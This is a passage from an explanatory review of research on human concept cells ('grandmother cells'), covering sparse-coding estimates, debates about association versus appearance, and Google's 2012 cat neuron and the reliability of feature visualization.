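They averaged the resulting curves over the 34 sessions. With the 2005 experiment's response threshold of five standard deviations, the average curve peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. Lowering the threshold to three standard deviations raised the mean to 1.2%, so the estimate depends on how strong a reaction has to be to count as a response. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

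If a typical picture activates 0.23% of the billion or so neurons in the medial temporal lobes, it activates just over 2 million cells. At 0.54%, it activates about 5 million, and each cell responds to 50 to 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 things a person knows. Rey and colleagues attribute to the same work an estimate of fewer than a million cells per concept, but that would require the fraction of active neurons to be below 0.1%. The lower figures in the later literature, including the Scientific American article, are better read as guesses about how much the biases below reduce the estimate.

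### Why most cells may cover far fewer

One of Waydo and colleagues' checks suggests that cells do not all share the same a. If a were 0.54% for every cell, about 16 of the 42 units in an average session should have responded to at least one picture. Only about eight did, but together they responded to almost as many pictures as the model predicted for all 16.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this with later data that included how many pictures each unit responded to. They compared a model in which all cells have the same value of a with one that has two groups of cells, each with its own value. The table shows the counts for 1,194 hippocampal units, from patients who saw about 97 pictures, next to the approximate counts expected under each fitted model.

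| Pictures that made the unit respond | Units observed | Same a for all cells | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 927 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| Two | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Three or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

A model with a single group of units cannot produce both so many silent units and so many with three or more responses. A model with two groups fits better. In it, about 6% of the units respond to 2.6% of things, and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%. This model also fits the entorhinal cortex well, but it fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex, a nearby region, poorly. Magyar and Collins do not think the two groups must be different kinds of cell, since a cell that does not respond to film stars might respond to many tunes.

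The average over all units is still about 0.25%, so the number of cells per concept hardly changes, but most cells are far below that average, which greatly changes the number of concepts per cell. According to the fitted model, about 99 of the 113 units with exactly one response belong to the quieter group. A cell that responds to one person in a set of a hundred pictures is therefore more likely to cover 10 to 30 things than 50 to 150.

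Electrodes miss many quiet cells. In one part of the rat hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers typically identify one to five units per electrode. The rest may be silent throughout the session. Magyar and Collins show that if the electrodes detect only one cell in K, the quieter group's a must be divided by about K, and they think K could be as high as ten.

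Spike sorting can merge the spikes of several cells into one unit. Six of the eight invariant units that responded to two things in the 2005 study were multiunits, so some of those double responses may come from merged cells. *Plugging in to Human Memory* (Quian Quiroga, 2019) describes a wire in the amygdala whose pooled spikes responded to five celebrities. After sorting, one unit responded only to Jennifer Lopez, another to Kris Kristofferson, Kenny Rogers and Mel Gibson, and a multiunit mainly to Sandra Bullock. Merging thus accounts for some of the cells that seem to cover several things, but not all. Sorting also tends to absorb small groups of spikes into larger ones, which hides the quietest cells.

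The opposite mistake is to split one cell's spikes between two units. Both units will usually respond to the same pictures. But if the cell responds only weakly to a picture, both units may fall short of the required two spikes, and the cell will look more selective than it is.

Magyar and Collins corrected for units that merged two cells by assuming that 34% of units contained one cell and the rest two. With this correction, the quieter group grew to 96% of cells, and its *a*, the fraction of things a cell responds to, fell to 0.06%. The next table converts the estimates into the number of things a cell responds to, assuming a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 things.

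| Estimate for the hippocampus or the whole medial temporal lobe | Share of things, a | Things per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Waydo and colleagues, mean | 0.54% | 50–150 |
| Waydo and colleagues, peak | 0.23% | 23–69 |
| Magyar and Collins, busier 6% of units | 2.6% | 260–780 |
| Magyar and Collins, quieter 94% of units | 0.1% | 10–30 |
| Quieter group, corrected for merged cells | 0.06% | 6–18 |
| Same, if electrodes detect one cell in ten | 0.006% | 2 or fewer |

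The true figure is probably lower still, because the pictures used likely produced more responses than a random sample of everything the patient can recognise would have. Researchers pick people and places the patient knows, and cells respond most often to relatives and to the researchers running the experiment, less often to celebrities and least often to strangers.

Other considerations raise the estimate. Some recorded cells may have nothing to do with recognising things, and if so, their failure to respond should not count. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. The total number of things a person knows is also uncertain. Magyar and Collins consider 30,000 far too low, because people know tens of thousands of words and can remember thousands of pictures seen in a single day. They think the total, including memories of single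 events, could be in the hundreds of thousands or millions. If the total is a million, even 0.06% of it is 600 things.

That 600 need not all belong to one cell, because a single picture can bring several concepts to mind. A photograph of Aniston might also activate the memory of an episode of *Friends*, and a cell for the episode would then respond to her. Magyar and Collins express this as

a = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

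so if each picture activates ten concepts, 600 becomes 60 concepts per cell. Waydo and colleagues raise another possibility, that the cells keep track of perhaps a few hundred things that matter at the moment. A cell might then respond to only one or a few of those. Rey and colleagues give an example that fits this: a cell that responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, in a patient who had no particular interest in the royal family.

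The recordings support a sparse code but do not show how many concepts each cell covers. The figure of 50 to 150 depends on all cells being alike, which the later data contradict. A typical cell might cover one concept or several hundred, depending mainly on how many cells the electrodes miss and what counts as a separate concept.

### Whether to call them grandmother cells

Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the label "grandmother cell" from the start. They took it to mean that a single neuron codes uniquely for one thing. They argued against this by citing the units with two preferences, the tiny share of possible pictures they could show, and how easily they had found pictures that made a cell respond. They also rejected the opposite extreme, a fully distributed code, because each cell would then respond to many similar pictures. They proposed a sparse code that is also "explicit",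 meaning that a very small number of cells is in principle enough to tell who is in the picture.

A cell can be informative even if it responds to more than one concept. If it responds to 0.54% of 20,000 things, its firing narrows the possibilities to about 108. If a second, independent and equally selective cell also fires, then on average less than one wrong candidate remains.

Rey and colleagues describe the grandmother cell as a one-to-one match between a single neuron and a single concept. The recordings all but rule this out, because researchers would be very unlikely to find an Aniston cell if there were only one in a billion. But Lettvin's story had thousands of mother cells, so having many cells per concept does not count against every version of the idea.

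Bowers defends a version of the theory in which a cell can respond weakly, below a threshold, to other things but contributes directly to representing only one familiar thing. The Winfrey cell's weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg is consistent with this version. Equally strong responses to snakes and spiders would count against it, unless the cell's one concept is something like "creepy animals". Bowers allows cells for general categories as well as for individuals, which makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can often find a broader concept that covers both things that a cell responds to strongly.

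Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, uses a less strict definition, counting a cell as a grandmother cell if it represents a complex, abstract concept regardless of its form. He includes cells for categories such as animals or houses, although most of the evidence for those comes from pictures alone. He also cites an experiment in which patients looked at two overlaid pictures and tried to make one clearer by thinking about it, with the firing of their own cells controlling the display. They succeeded in 69% of 864 trials, so the cells responded to thoughts as well as pictures. This is strong evidence of invariance, but it does not show that a cell represents only one concept.

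Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe are tuned this way. In the 2005 data, the 51 invariant units make up 39% of the 132 responsive units but only 5% of all units recorded.

A cell whose activity has a meaning of its own can still belong to a population code. In the example above, each cell's firing carries a real but incomplete meaning, "one of these 108 things", and the pair completes it. Roy argues otherwise in a 2020 commentary on Barwich, on the grounds that only the pattern has meaning in a population code. He has a better case against Barwich's claim that grandmother cells and concept cells assume different kinds of learning, with grandmother cells built up step by step from simpler visual cells and concept cells formed by association. Gross wrote that the grandmother cell was originally supposed to respond to several senses, and Roy argues that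 this would require association too.

Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, defend distributed codes. They accept that some neurons are highly selective, but they argue that Bowers considers too narrow a range of distributed codes, and that it is hard to tell from activity alone whether a code is distributed or gives each concept its own unit. Their example is a model of reading that has one unit for each word. The input "blur" strongly activates the "blur" unit but also partly activates the "blue" unit, because the words look alike. Someone who recorded from the "blue" unit would see it respond to both words and might wrongly conclude that the code is distributed.

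They also object that the brain has too few neurons to have one for each object, such as a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers gives the same answer as he gives to the argument from billions of possible faces. He adds that a general tulip cell may be enough, while cells at other stages of vision supply the details. Collins and Jin (2006) reach a similar compromise by calculation in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*. They show that a grandmother-cell code can store information efficiently, but only alongside other cells that represent the input in a distributed way.

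The remaining disagreement between Bowers and his critics is about a cell's weaker responses. Bowers considers them a side effect of similarity, which the rest of the brain ignores. If the code is distributed, they are part of how the brain represents the other things the cell responds to. Deciding between these views requires knowing what the cells that receive the signal do with a weak response, which the patients' electrodes did not measure.

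## Other explanations of concept cells: association, appearance and context

A cell that responds strongly to a picture may not be responding to the thing pictured. The strictest recent count of concept cells comes from Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,415 units from 17 epilepsy patients, who learned a short illustrated story in the evening and retold it from memory.

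| Requirement | Units that met it | Units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable recording through the night | 1,415 | – |
| Response to at least one picture | 339 | 1,076 |
| Response to exactly one picture | 314 | 25 |
| Response to the written name too | 86 | 228 |

The first cut removes units that did not respond to any picture, although any of them might have responded to something the patient did not see. The second removes units that responded to several pictures. The third removes units that responded to a picture but not to its name, because their responses may depend on how the thing looks. It may also remove some units that nobody tested with names, since the patients in four early sessions saw only pictures. In the amygdala, 43% of the units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to its name, compared with 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex.

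"Exactly one" is a weaker condition than it seems, because the count comes from later sessions that usually used only about nine pictures. The researchers had shown each patient 100 to 150 pictures that morning and selected up to twelve that appeared to make some unit respond. If a unit responds to one of nine random things, its silence for the other eight shows, with 95% confidence, only that it responds to at most about 31% of everything. Because the pictures were selected this way, the 24% of units with a response also cannot be compared with the share that would respond to a random set.

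Niediek and colleagues showed patients the chosen pictures and names in a short session before they learned the story, and report that the units already had their preferences. The final classification of units is weaker evidence of their original preferences, because it pooled this session with one held after the story and also accepted responses from the next morning. The story deliberately linked the pictures, so this procedure could have excluded a unit as unselective if it began to respond to a second picture because of that link.

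### Cells that respond to related people

The review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Ison and colleagues in 2015, in which patients learned to associate pairs of previously unrelated concepts. Some cells that had responded to one member of a pair quickly began to respond to the other as well.

One explanation is that the cell fired because the second picture reminded the patient of the first. If so, the cell should respond later to the second picture than to the first. In about half of the cases, the two response delays did not differ significantly, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga take as evidence that the cell's own tuning had changed. The other half are compatible with the patient being reminded. Later work, including a 2016 study by De Falco and colleagues, found that cells also respond to things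 the patient has long associated with each other.

These findings make it harder to say what a cell's concept is. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to several photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name, and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. Because all three men acted in the *Rocky* films, Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that the cell reflected an association from the patient's own experience rather than the category "characters in *Rocky*".

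The result for Stallone's picture does not settle this. Mr. T and Lundgren played boxers who fight Rocky, and Stallone played Rocky, so "Rocky's opponents" fits all three results. A picture of Carl Weathers, who played Rocky's opponent in the first two films, would have tested that label. Even if the cell had not responded to him, a narrower category might still have fitted, which is why Bowers's theory is hard to refute.

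Researchers can more easily test whether a cell responds to a cluster of associated things if they measure the associations separately, before looking at the cell's responses, for example by asking the patient to rate how closely pairs of people are related. Even then, the cluster may change. Niediek and colleagues found that many cells kept the same preference for at least 24 hours, and they argue that concept cells, unlike rodent place cells, are not reassigned for each new experience. This is compatible with Ison's result if cells keep their old preference while gaining a new one. In that case, a test of whether a cell responds to only one concept describes the cell at one time, and the result may not hold after the patient has met two people together.

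### Cells that respond to a region of similar-looking faces

The cell that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow seems to reflect association, but the two are also blonde women of similar age. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that resemblance explains why many cells respond to several people.

The patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. The researchers ran the photographs through a network trained to recognise faces and compressed its activations into a two-dimensional map, on which photographs of similar-looking faces lie close together. They marked on the map how strongly a cell had fired for each photograph and smoothed these values into a continuous map of firing. They then shuffled the responses among the photographs 1,000 times. They concluded that the cell was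 tuned to a region of the map if the real firing there was higher than in nearly all the shuffled versions and the region was large enough.

In region-based feature coding, a cell fires for faces inside a bounded region of face space, whoever they belong to, and less for faces outside it. This differs from the axis code in monkey face patches, where a cell fires more the closer a face is to one end of a line through that space.

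Of 1,577 cells, 155 responded to particular people, 53 to one person and 102 to several. For 42 of those 102, all the preferred people lay in a single region. But people who look alike are often also related in patients' minds. Five patients rated pairs of celebrities on how related they were and how similar they looked, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. Cao and colleagues therefore checked whether a cell's preferred people were unusually similar in appearance, unusually closely associated, or both.

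| What the cell's preferred people shared | Cells |
|---|---|
| Appearance only | 16 |
| Association only | 6 |
| Both | 21 |
| Neither | 19 |

The 16 cells in the first row are the best evidence for the appearance explanation, and the six in the second row show that association cannot be reduced to appearance. For the largest group, the comparison does not show which of the two matters.

Faces that patients do not know are a cleaner test because shared films or friendships cannot explain the response. The regions fitted to celebrities also predicted responses to new faces, including unfamiliar ones. In an earlier experiment, Cao, Todorov and colleagues found region coding with computer-generated faces that did not depict real people (*Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus*, 2022).

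### From faces to objects

*A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) also looked for region coding, this time in responses to objects, with 3,173 cells in four experiments. In the first experiment, patients saw 500 pictures from 50 categories, such as cats, furniture and musical instruments. The researchers built the map from a network trained to recognise objects. Of the 874 cells in this experiment, 89 were tuned to a region of the map, and these regions contained on average about 22 pictures from five categories. Only 3.2% of cells followed an axis, fewer than expected by chance.

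Some responses matched regions of the network's feature space better than they matched the labelled categories. One picture labelled "apple" showed an indoor scene with pictures of apples in it, and the network's features placed it among the chairs. A cell that responded to chairs also responded to this picture, but not to other apples. An experimenter who sorted the pictures by label would have counted this response as a false alarm. The example suggests that the cell responded to the picture's resemblance to the chair pictures rather than to the category "apple", but it might also have responded to the idea of a room.

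A region found in one set of pictures should predict a cell's responses to another set. The researchers could test this for 22 cells, using pictures from a different collection. Pictures inside the region produced slightly stronger responses than pictures outside it, but the difference of 0.16 standard deviations (one-tailed P = 0.04) is weak evidence. In a memory experiment that gave better evidence, patients studied 100 pictures and later saw 50 of them again, mixed with 50 new ones. Regions that the researchers found for 116 cells during the study phase predicted stronger responses in the later phase, including to the new pictures.

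In the same experiment, the regions of individual cells were unstable. Only 30 of the 116 cells had a region in both phases, and in 16 of these the two regions overlapped by more than half. About 14 cells would have had a region in both phases by chance, even if having one in the first phase were unrelated to having one in the second. Cao and colleagues suggest that the cells adapt to the demands of learning and recognition, but many of the regions could also be noise.

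### Are the responses about appearance after all?

Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject the appearance account. They argue that many of the responses could be false positives, because patients saw each picture only once and the threshold for a response was just two standard deviations. They also find the regions oddly shaped, with weak responses inside and strong ones outside. They add that the cells respond at 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception, and that relationships among the people pictured could explain the tuning.

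The threshold and delay they cite match those in the face study, so the objection about false positives has some force there. The first test for cells that respond to particular people had a 5% false positive rate, so about 79 of the 1,577 cells would pass it by chance. Since 155 cells passed both this test and the threshold, up to about half of them could be false positives. Showing each photograph only once is less of a problem than it seems for a claim about a person, because each celebrity appeared in ten photographs.

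The objection about timing is weaker. The cells that responded at 438 milliseconds were those that responded to only one person. Cells tuned to a region containing several people responded at 264 milliseconds, and cells whose preferred people were associated responded at 387. This order would be expected if the region cells depend more directly on vision. But 264 milliseconds is too late to rule out recognition, since electrodes in human visual cortex record responses to objects after about 140 milliseconds.

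The object study has some of the same weaknesses. Patients saw most pictures once, and the threshold for a response to a category was even lower, at 1.5 standard deviations above baseline. By the same reasoning as before, about 44 of its 121 category cells could be false positives. But regions drawn from noise alone would not predict responses to new pictures, so false positives cannot explain the whole result, though they are still a good reason to distrust the region drawn for any one cell.

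The argument from relationships applies only partly to objects. The researchers used unfamiliar pictures that had no personal meaning for the patients, so the patients' personal history with them cannot explain why a cell responded to several of them, but general knowledge still can. A patient who has never seen a particular chair knows that it is furniture and belongs indoors. Chairs also resemble each other in appearance and use.

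An experiment to separate the effects of association and appearance would test the same cell with things that look alike but are unrelated and things that are related but look different, showing each many times.

| What the patient sees | If the cell follows appearance | If the cell follows association |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who looks like the cell's preferred person | Responds | Stays silent |
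| A close associate who looks different | Stays silent | Responds |
| The preferred person's written name | Stays silent | Responds |

The Mr. T cell passes the last two tests for association, since Lundgren looks nothing like him. Niediek and colleagues' 86 concept cells pass the last one. Smell provides a similar test. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) recorded from 17 patients who smelled 15 odours and saw pictures. Some cells responded to both an odour and a matching picture, which no visual feature can explain.

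Both accounts are therefore probably right about different cells. Some of the 228 units that responded to a picture but not its name might be region cells, but Niediek and colleagues did not test them with look-alikes.

The appearance explanation has become less purely visual. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the map from electrical recordings of patients' visual cortex instead of directly from a network's activations. They found that 106 of 928 cells in the amygdala and hippocampus were tuned to a region of this map. One of the map's two dimensions runs from natural to artificial objects and the other from animate to inanimate ones, so both concern what things are as well as how they look. The face study had attributed its results to visual features "rather than associations of known concepts",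 but the 2026 paper describes the cells as responding to objects with both perceptual and conceptual similarities.

### Several views of each object

A more basic challenge is that concept cells might be rare outside the experiments designed to find them. In *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) recorded from the hippocampus and amygdala during a single viewing session, which they considered more natural than repeated sessions. According to *Visual objects are represented by a distributed network in the human brain* (Medical Xpress, 2015), patients saw four representations of each concept, including names, six times each, and had to say whether each one stood for a person or for an animal or landmark.

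Across 432 well-isolated cells, the average cell encoded 26% of the objects. In the hippocampus, 28% of cells encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. The figures for the amygdala were similar. Only one of the 1,532 recorded neurons behaved like the concept cells of earlier studies. Valdez and colleagues concluded that typical cells in these areas respond to a considerable range of objects across categories, as in a distributed code.

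Using several views cannot explain why the results differ from the earlier ones, because Quian Quiroga and colleagues also used several pictures of each person or thing in 2005. The newer study's researchers suggest that repetition explains the difference. Medical Xpress reports that patients in previous studies saw the same picture up to 50 times, which could have trained cells to respond selectively. But the 2005 experiment showed each picture only six times per session, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite later evidence that concept cells respond the first time a patient sees the picture in an experiment.

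Stimulus selection explains part of the difference. Without a screening session like the one in 2005, few cells will be tested with their preferred concept, so researchers should find few concept cells in a single session even if the code is sparse.

Selection cannot explain the 26%, though. Waydo and colleagues estimated that a cell responds to 0.54% of things, almost 50 times less, and choosing effective pictures would have raised their figure. The two studies probably differ in what they count as a response. Waydo and colleagues counted only strong increases in firing, while the distributed code that Medical Xpress describes consists of small changes in thousands of cells. A cell can fire hard for one person and change its rate slightly for many others, so it would count as sparse in one study and distributed in the other. Counting cells cannot settle this disagreement about weak responses,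 which also divides Bowers from his critics.

### When the task brings another concept to mind

A neuron can also respond strongly to the "wrong" picture because of what the patient is thinking. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, showed twelve patients a question such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?", then two pictures to compare, one after the other. They identified 61 concept neurons, which responded to one of the four pictures used in a session and also to questions that named it.

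One cell responded most strongly to a picture of a tie. When a picture of a strawberry followed the tie, the cell fired again while the strawberry was shown, about 400 milliseconds later than its usual response to the tie. Of the 61 cells, 33 responded in this way to pictures that otherwise drew no response.

Two control tasks tested whether the order of the pictures was enough to cause this. In one, the patient saw the same kind of sequence but only counted red crosses between the pictures, and the late response disappeared. In the other, the question named a third thing, and the patient had to compare both pictures with it. A tie shown first no longer caused a response to the next picture. But when the question mentioned the tie, about a quarter to a third of the cells responded during both of the following pictures, though neither showed a tie.

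Bausch and colleagues conclude that concept cells fire whenever a patient's attention turns to their preferred concept. The cells' late response was reliable only when the question was about the things in the pictures, and it did not differ significantly from zero when patients had to say which picture was brighter.

On this interpretation, "tie" is a good label for the cell, but the cell doesn't fire only in response to pictures of ties. An experimenter who recorded only the pictures on the screen would count the response to the strawberry as a false alarm, and might even label the cell "tie or strawberry". The delay helps to distinguish a "tie" cell from a "tie or strawberry" cell, as it does in the experiments on newly learned pairs. A control task that uses the same pictures but doesn't require the comparison is more convincing.

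Other studies suggest that the setting alone has little effect on how concept cells respond. Niediek and colleagues describe the cells as representing their contents independently of context, and in 2025 Rey and colleagues also reported a lack of context effects. These findings are consistent with the tie experiment, in which the cell kept its preference throughout and the task determined when the patient thought of a tie.

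In the 2022 study with generated faces, patients judged the same faces for trustworthiness in one task and dominance in another. The link between firing and these social traits changed with the instructions, but region coding did not. A label such as "trustworthy face" therefore needs testing under more than one instruction.

### Meaning in speech and sentences

Researchers can also test concept cells during spoken recall, without a picture on screen. When Niediek and colleagues' patients retold the story, each picture appeared only after they had named it. In the five seconds before it appeared, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more if the patient was recalling the cell's preferred concept rather than another. Cells in the parahippocampal cortex showed no such difference. This is further evidence that many hippocampal and amygdala cells do not depend on appearance, although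 the patients had seen all the pictures shortly before.

Cells elsewhere in the brain can also respond to the meanings of spoken words, but to a broader range of meanings than concept cells do. Jamali and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded from the left prefrontal cortex while people listened to sentences and stories. Some cells responded selectively to words from one area of meaning, and could distinguish words that sound the same but mean different things. Their responses also depended on the sentence around a word. A list of isolated words would therefore be a poor test of such a cell, and even a cell that passed would be selective for a group of related meanings rather than a single concept.

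## Google's cat neuron

Recordings of brain cells that respond to particular people also influenced AI research. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google (2011) cited the 2005 experiment as a sign that the brain may contain "grandmother neurons". They wanted to know whether an artificial network could develop such neurons from unlabelled pictures. If it could, a baby might in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them.

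### Ten million video stills

The training set was one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion adjustable weights, and its nine layers consisted of a three-layer stage repeated three times. In each stage, the first layer computed weighted sums over small patches of its input. The second combined neighbouring results, so its output changed little when a pattern shifted slightly. The third adjusted each value relative to its neighbours, a step called local contrast normalisation.

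The network was an autoencoder, which means that it learned to reproduce its own input. For each stage, training minimised

error in rebuilding the input + 0.1 × total activity of the second layer

The first term favors weights that preserve information about the picture, and the second favors weights that leave most second-layer neurons nearly inactive for any one picture. Neither term refers to cats or any other category. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

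### How the researchers found the neurons

Le and colleagues trained the network without labels, but they needed labelled pictures to find out which neuron responded to what. For faces, they mixed 13,026 photographs of faces with 23,974 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds for each neuron, kept the one that best separated faces from the rest, and reported the most accurate neuron in the network. They did the same with 10,000 cat faces among 18,409 other pictures, and with a set of human bodies in the same proportion.

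In all three sets, a program that always answered "no" would be right 64.8% of the time. The table compares this with the best neurons and the other baselines. A few figures differ by tenths of a percentage point between parts of the paper.

| Method | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
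| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| K-means clustering | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Best neuron, no contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best neuron, full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The linear filters were random pieces of training images, which the researchers compared directly with the test images. K-means groups images around typical examples.

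The cat neuron misclassified roughly 7,160 pictures, compared with 10,000 for always answering "no", so it made 28% fewer errors. The face neuron made 48% fewer. The cat neuron's accuracy does not show how many of its errors were missed cats and how many were false alarms. A neuron that responded to 28% of the cats and nothing else would have the same 74.8% accuracy as one that responded to every cat and 39% of the other pictures. If a quarter or fewer of the pictures in a collection showed cats, most of the second neuron's responses would be to other things.

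Le and colleagues used the same pictures to choose the neuron, set its threshold and measure its accuracy, which tends to inflate the score. But the network with random weights went through the same selection, and its best cat neuron reached only 66.0%. So most of the cat neuron's ten-point lead over always answering "no" must come from training.

### Controls for the face neuron

To test whether the network needed faces in its training data, Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a standard face-detection program found a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy at detecting faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter. Training on just any varied pictures would therefore not have produced an equally good face neuron. The program may have missed some faces, so the 72.5% does not show how accurate a network trained without any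 faces would be.

They also shifted and resized ten pictures of faces, and used ten series of photographs in which a head turns to the side. The neuron's average response held up across a range of these changes, so it was not just matching a template of a front-facing head of one size in one place. But ten faces are a small sample, and the neuron might also respond to other things with a similar shape.

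Le and colleagues reported these controls only for the face neuron. For the cat neuron, the evidence is its accuracy, the baselines and pictures of what activates it most. Its accuracy does not show how often it responded to dogs or foxes, because the other pictures were a random mixture. The cat pictures also came from a different collection than the others, so any consistent difference between the collections, such as how closely the photographers framed their subjects, could have raised the accuracy.

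### What the press reported

The work became famous in June 2012, when Markoff (2012) reported in the New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* that the network had "taught itself to recognize cats". Jeff Dean, who led the project with Andrew Ng, told Markoff that it "basically invented the concept of a cat". Ng was more cautious, and called the analogy between the network's parameters and the brain's synapses "loose and frankly awful".

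Google's own announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), was closer to the paper. It said that one artificial neuron had learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats. The paper supports that claim, which is only about how strongly the neuron responds. The word "recognize" suggests more, since the network had no output for "cat" until the researchers used 10,000 labelled pictures of cats to pick a neuron and a threshold. They also did not test whether the network used the neuron for anything.

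Some reports also merged two experiments. Datamation wrote that the network had taught itself to recognise cats "and 19,999 other items" with surprising accuracy. But Le and colleagues had added classifiers to the network and trained it further with ImageNet's labels. It then chose the right category out of about 22,000 in 15.8% of cases, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. Dean and Ng credited this gain to unlabelled data, but the same network reached 13.6% without training on unlabelled data, so about two-thirds of the improvement had another cause.

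### How the cat picture was made

Markoff wrote that the system had "assembled a dreamlike digital image of a cat", which could give the impression that the network had drawn it. The researchers computed the picture after training, by searching for the input that activated the neuron most:

x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

Here x is the list of pixel values, f(x) is the neuron's activation and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, then changes all the pixels slightly to raise it. It rescales the picture so that ‖x‖ is 1 again and repeats these steps until the activation stops rising. Without the rescaling, the program could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

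The search can get stuck on a picture that is better than its close variants but not the best overall. Le and colleagues therefore also looked at the test photographs that activated each neuron most. Those can also be misleading, since a few may rank high by chance.

Researchers now call such optimised pictures "feature visualizations". Later methods shift and rotate the picture during the search, because simple optimisation often produces patterns that look like noise. These adjustments make the results easier to interpret, but they may also create some of what a viewer sees. Le and colleagues fixed only ‖x‖, so the cat-like shape in their picture is better evidence about the neuron than an equally clear picture from a method that favours natural-looking results.

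### How well optimised images predict a neuron's responses

If an optimised image shows what a neuron detects, a person who has seen it should be able to predict the neuron's response to new photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels in InceptionV1. A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in a picture. Participants saw either optimised images or photographs that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

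With optimised images, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered faster. Experience with image networks made no significant difference. When participants saw only one example, as in many publications that present optimised images, accuracy was 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

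The comparison favors photographs in one way, because an example photograph can look like the right answer even to someone who does not understand what the channel detects. But people usually want to know how a unit responds to real pictures, so the test is reasonable.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. Photographs helped participants more than optimised images did in every network tested with both. Optimised images worked better for a network trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs than for the ordinary version, but still not as well as photographs.

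In all these tests, people judged the photographs that activated a unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs with two of the networks, accuracy fell close to chance with optimised images and dropped sharply with example photographs. People who had seen only the extremes could say little about the rest of a unit's behaviour. Looking only at extremes also made AlexNet's monarch butterfly unit look like a detector.

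### Images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images show almost anything. They took one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images. They then built a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is an optimised image. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. When they manipulated every unit in InceptionV1's last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

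Few researchers need to worry about sabotage, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer represents a known category. If the network processes a unit's optimised image like a photograph of that category, the two should activate similar neurons in earlier layers. Throughout the first two-thirds of the network, their activations were no more similar than those for photographs of unrelated categories, and the similarity rose only in the last third. An optimised image can therefore activate a unit by a different route than photographs do. The test covered only last-layer units, so the network might process optimised images for units in its middle layers more like photographs.

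Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and the inputs that produce them, is not generally enough to tell whether a new input's activation is nearer the top or the bottom. Suppose two neurons have the same highest- and lowest-activating images, but one responds strongly to most cats and weakly to cars, while the other does the reverse. Their optimised images would be identical. Such images can still be informative without guaranteeing a correct prediction, as the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses about a unit and other evidence to confirm those hypotheses. Olah and colleagues had already called for combining methods, which they had done for their curve neurons.

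### Selective units in untrained networks

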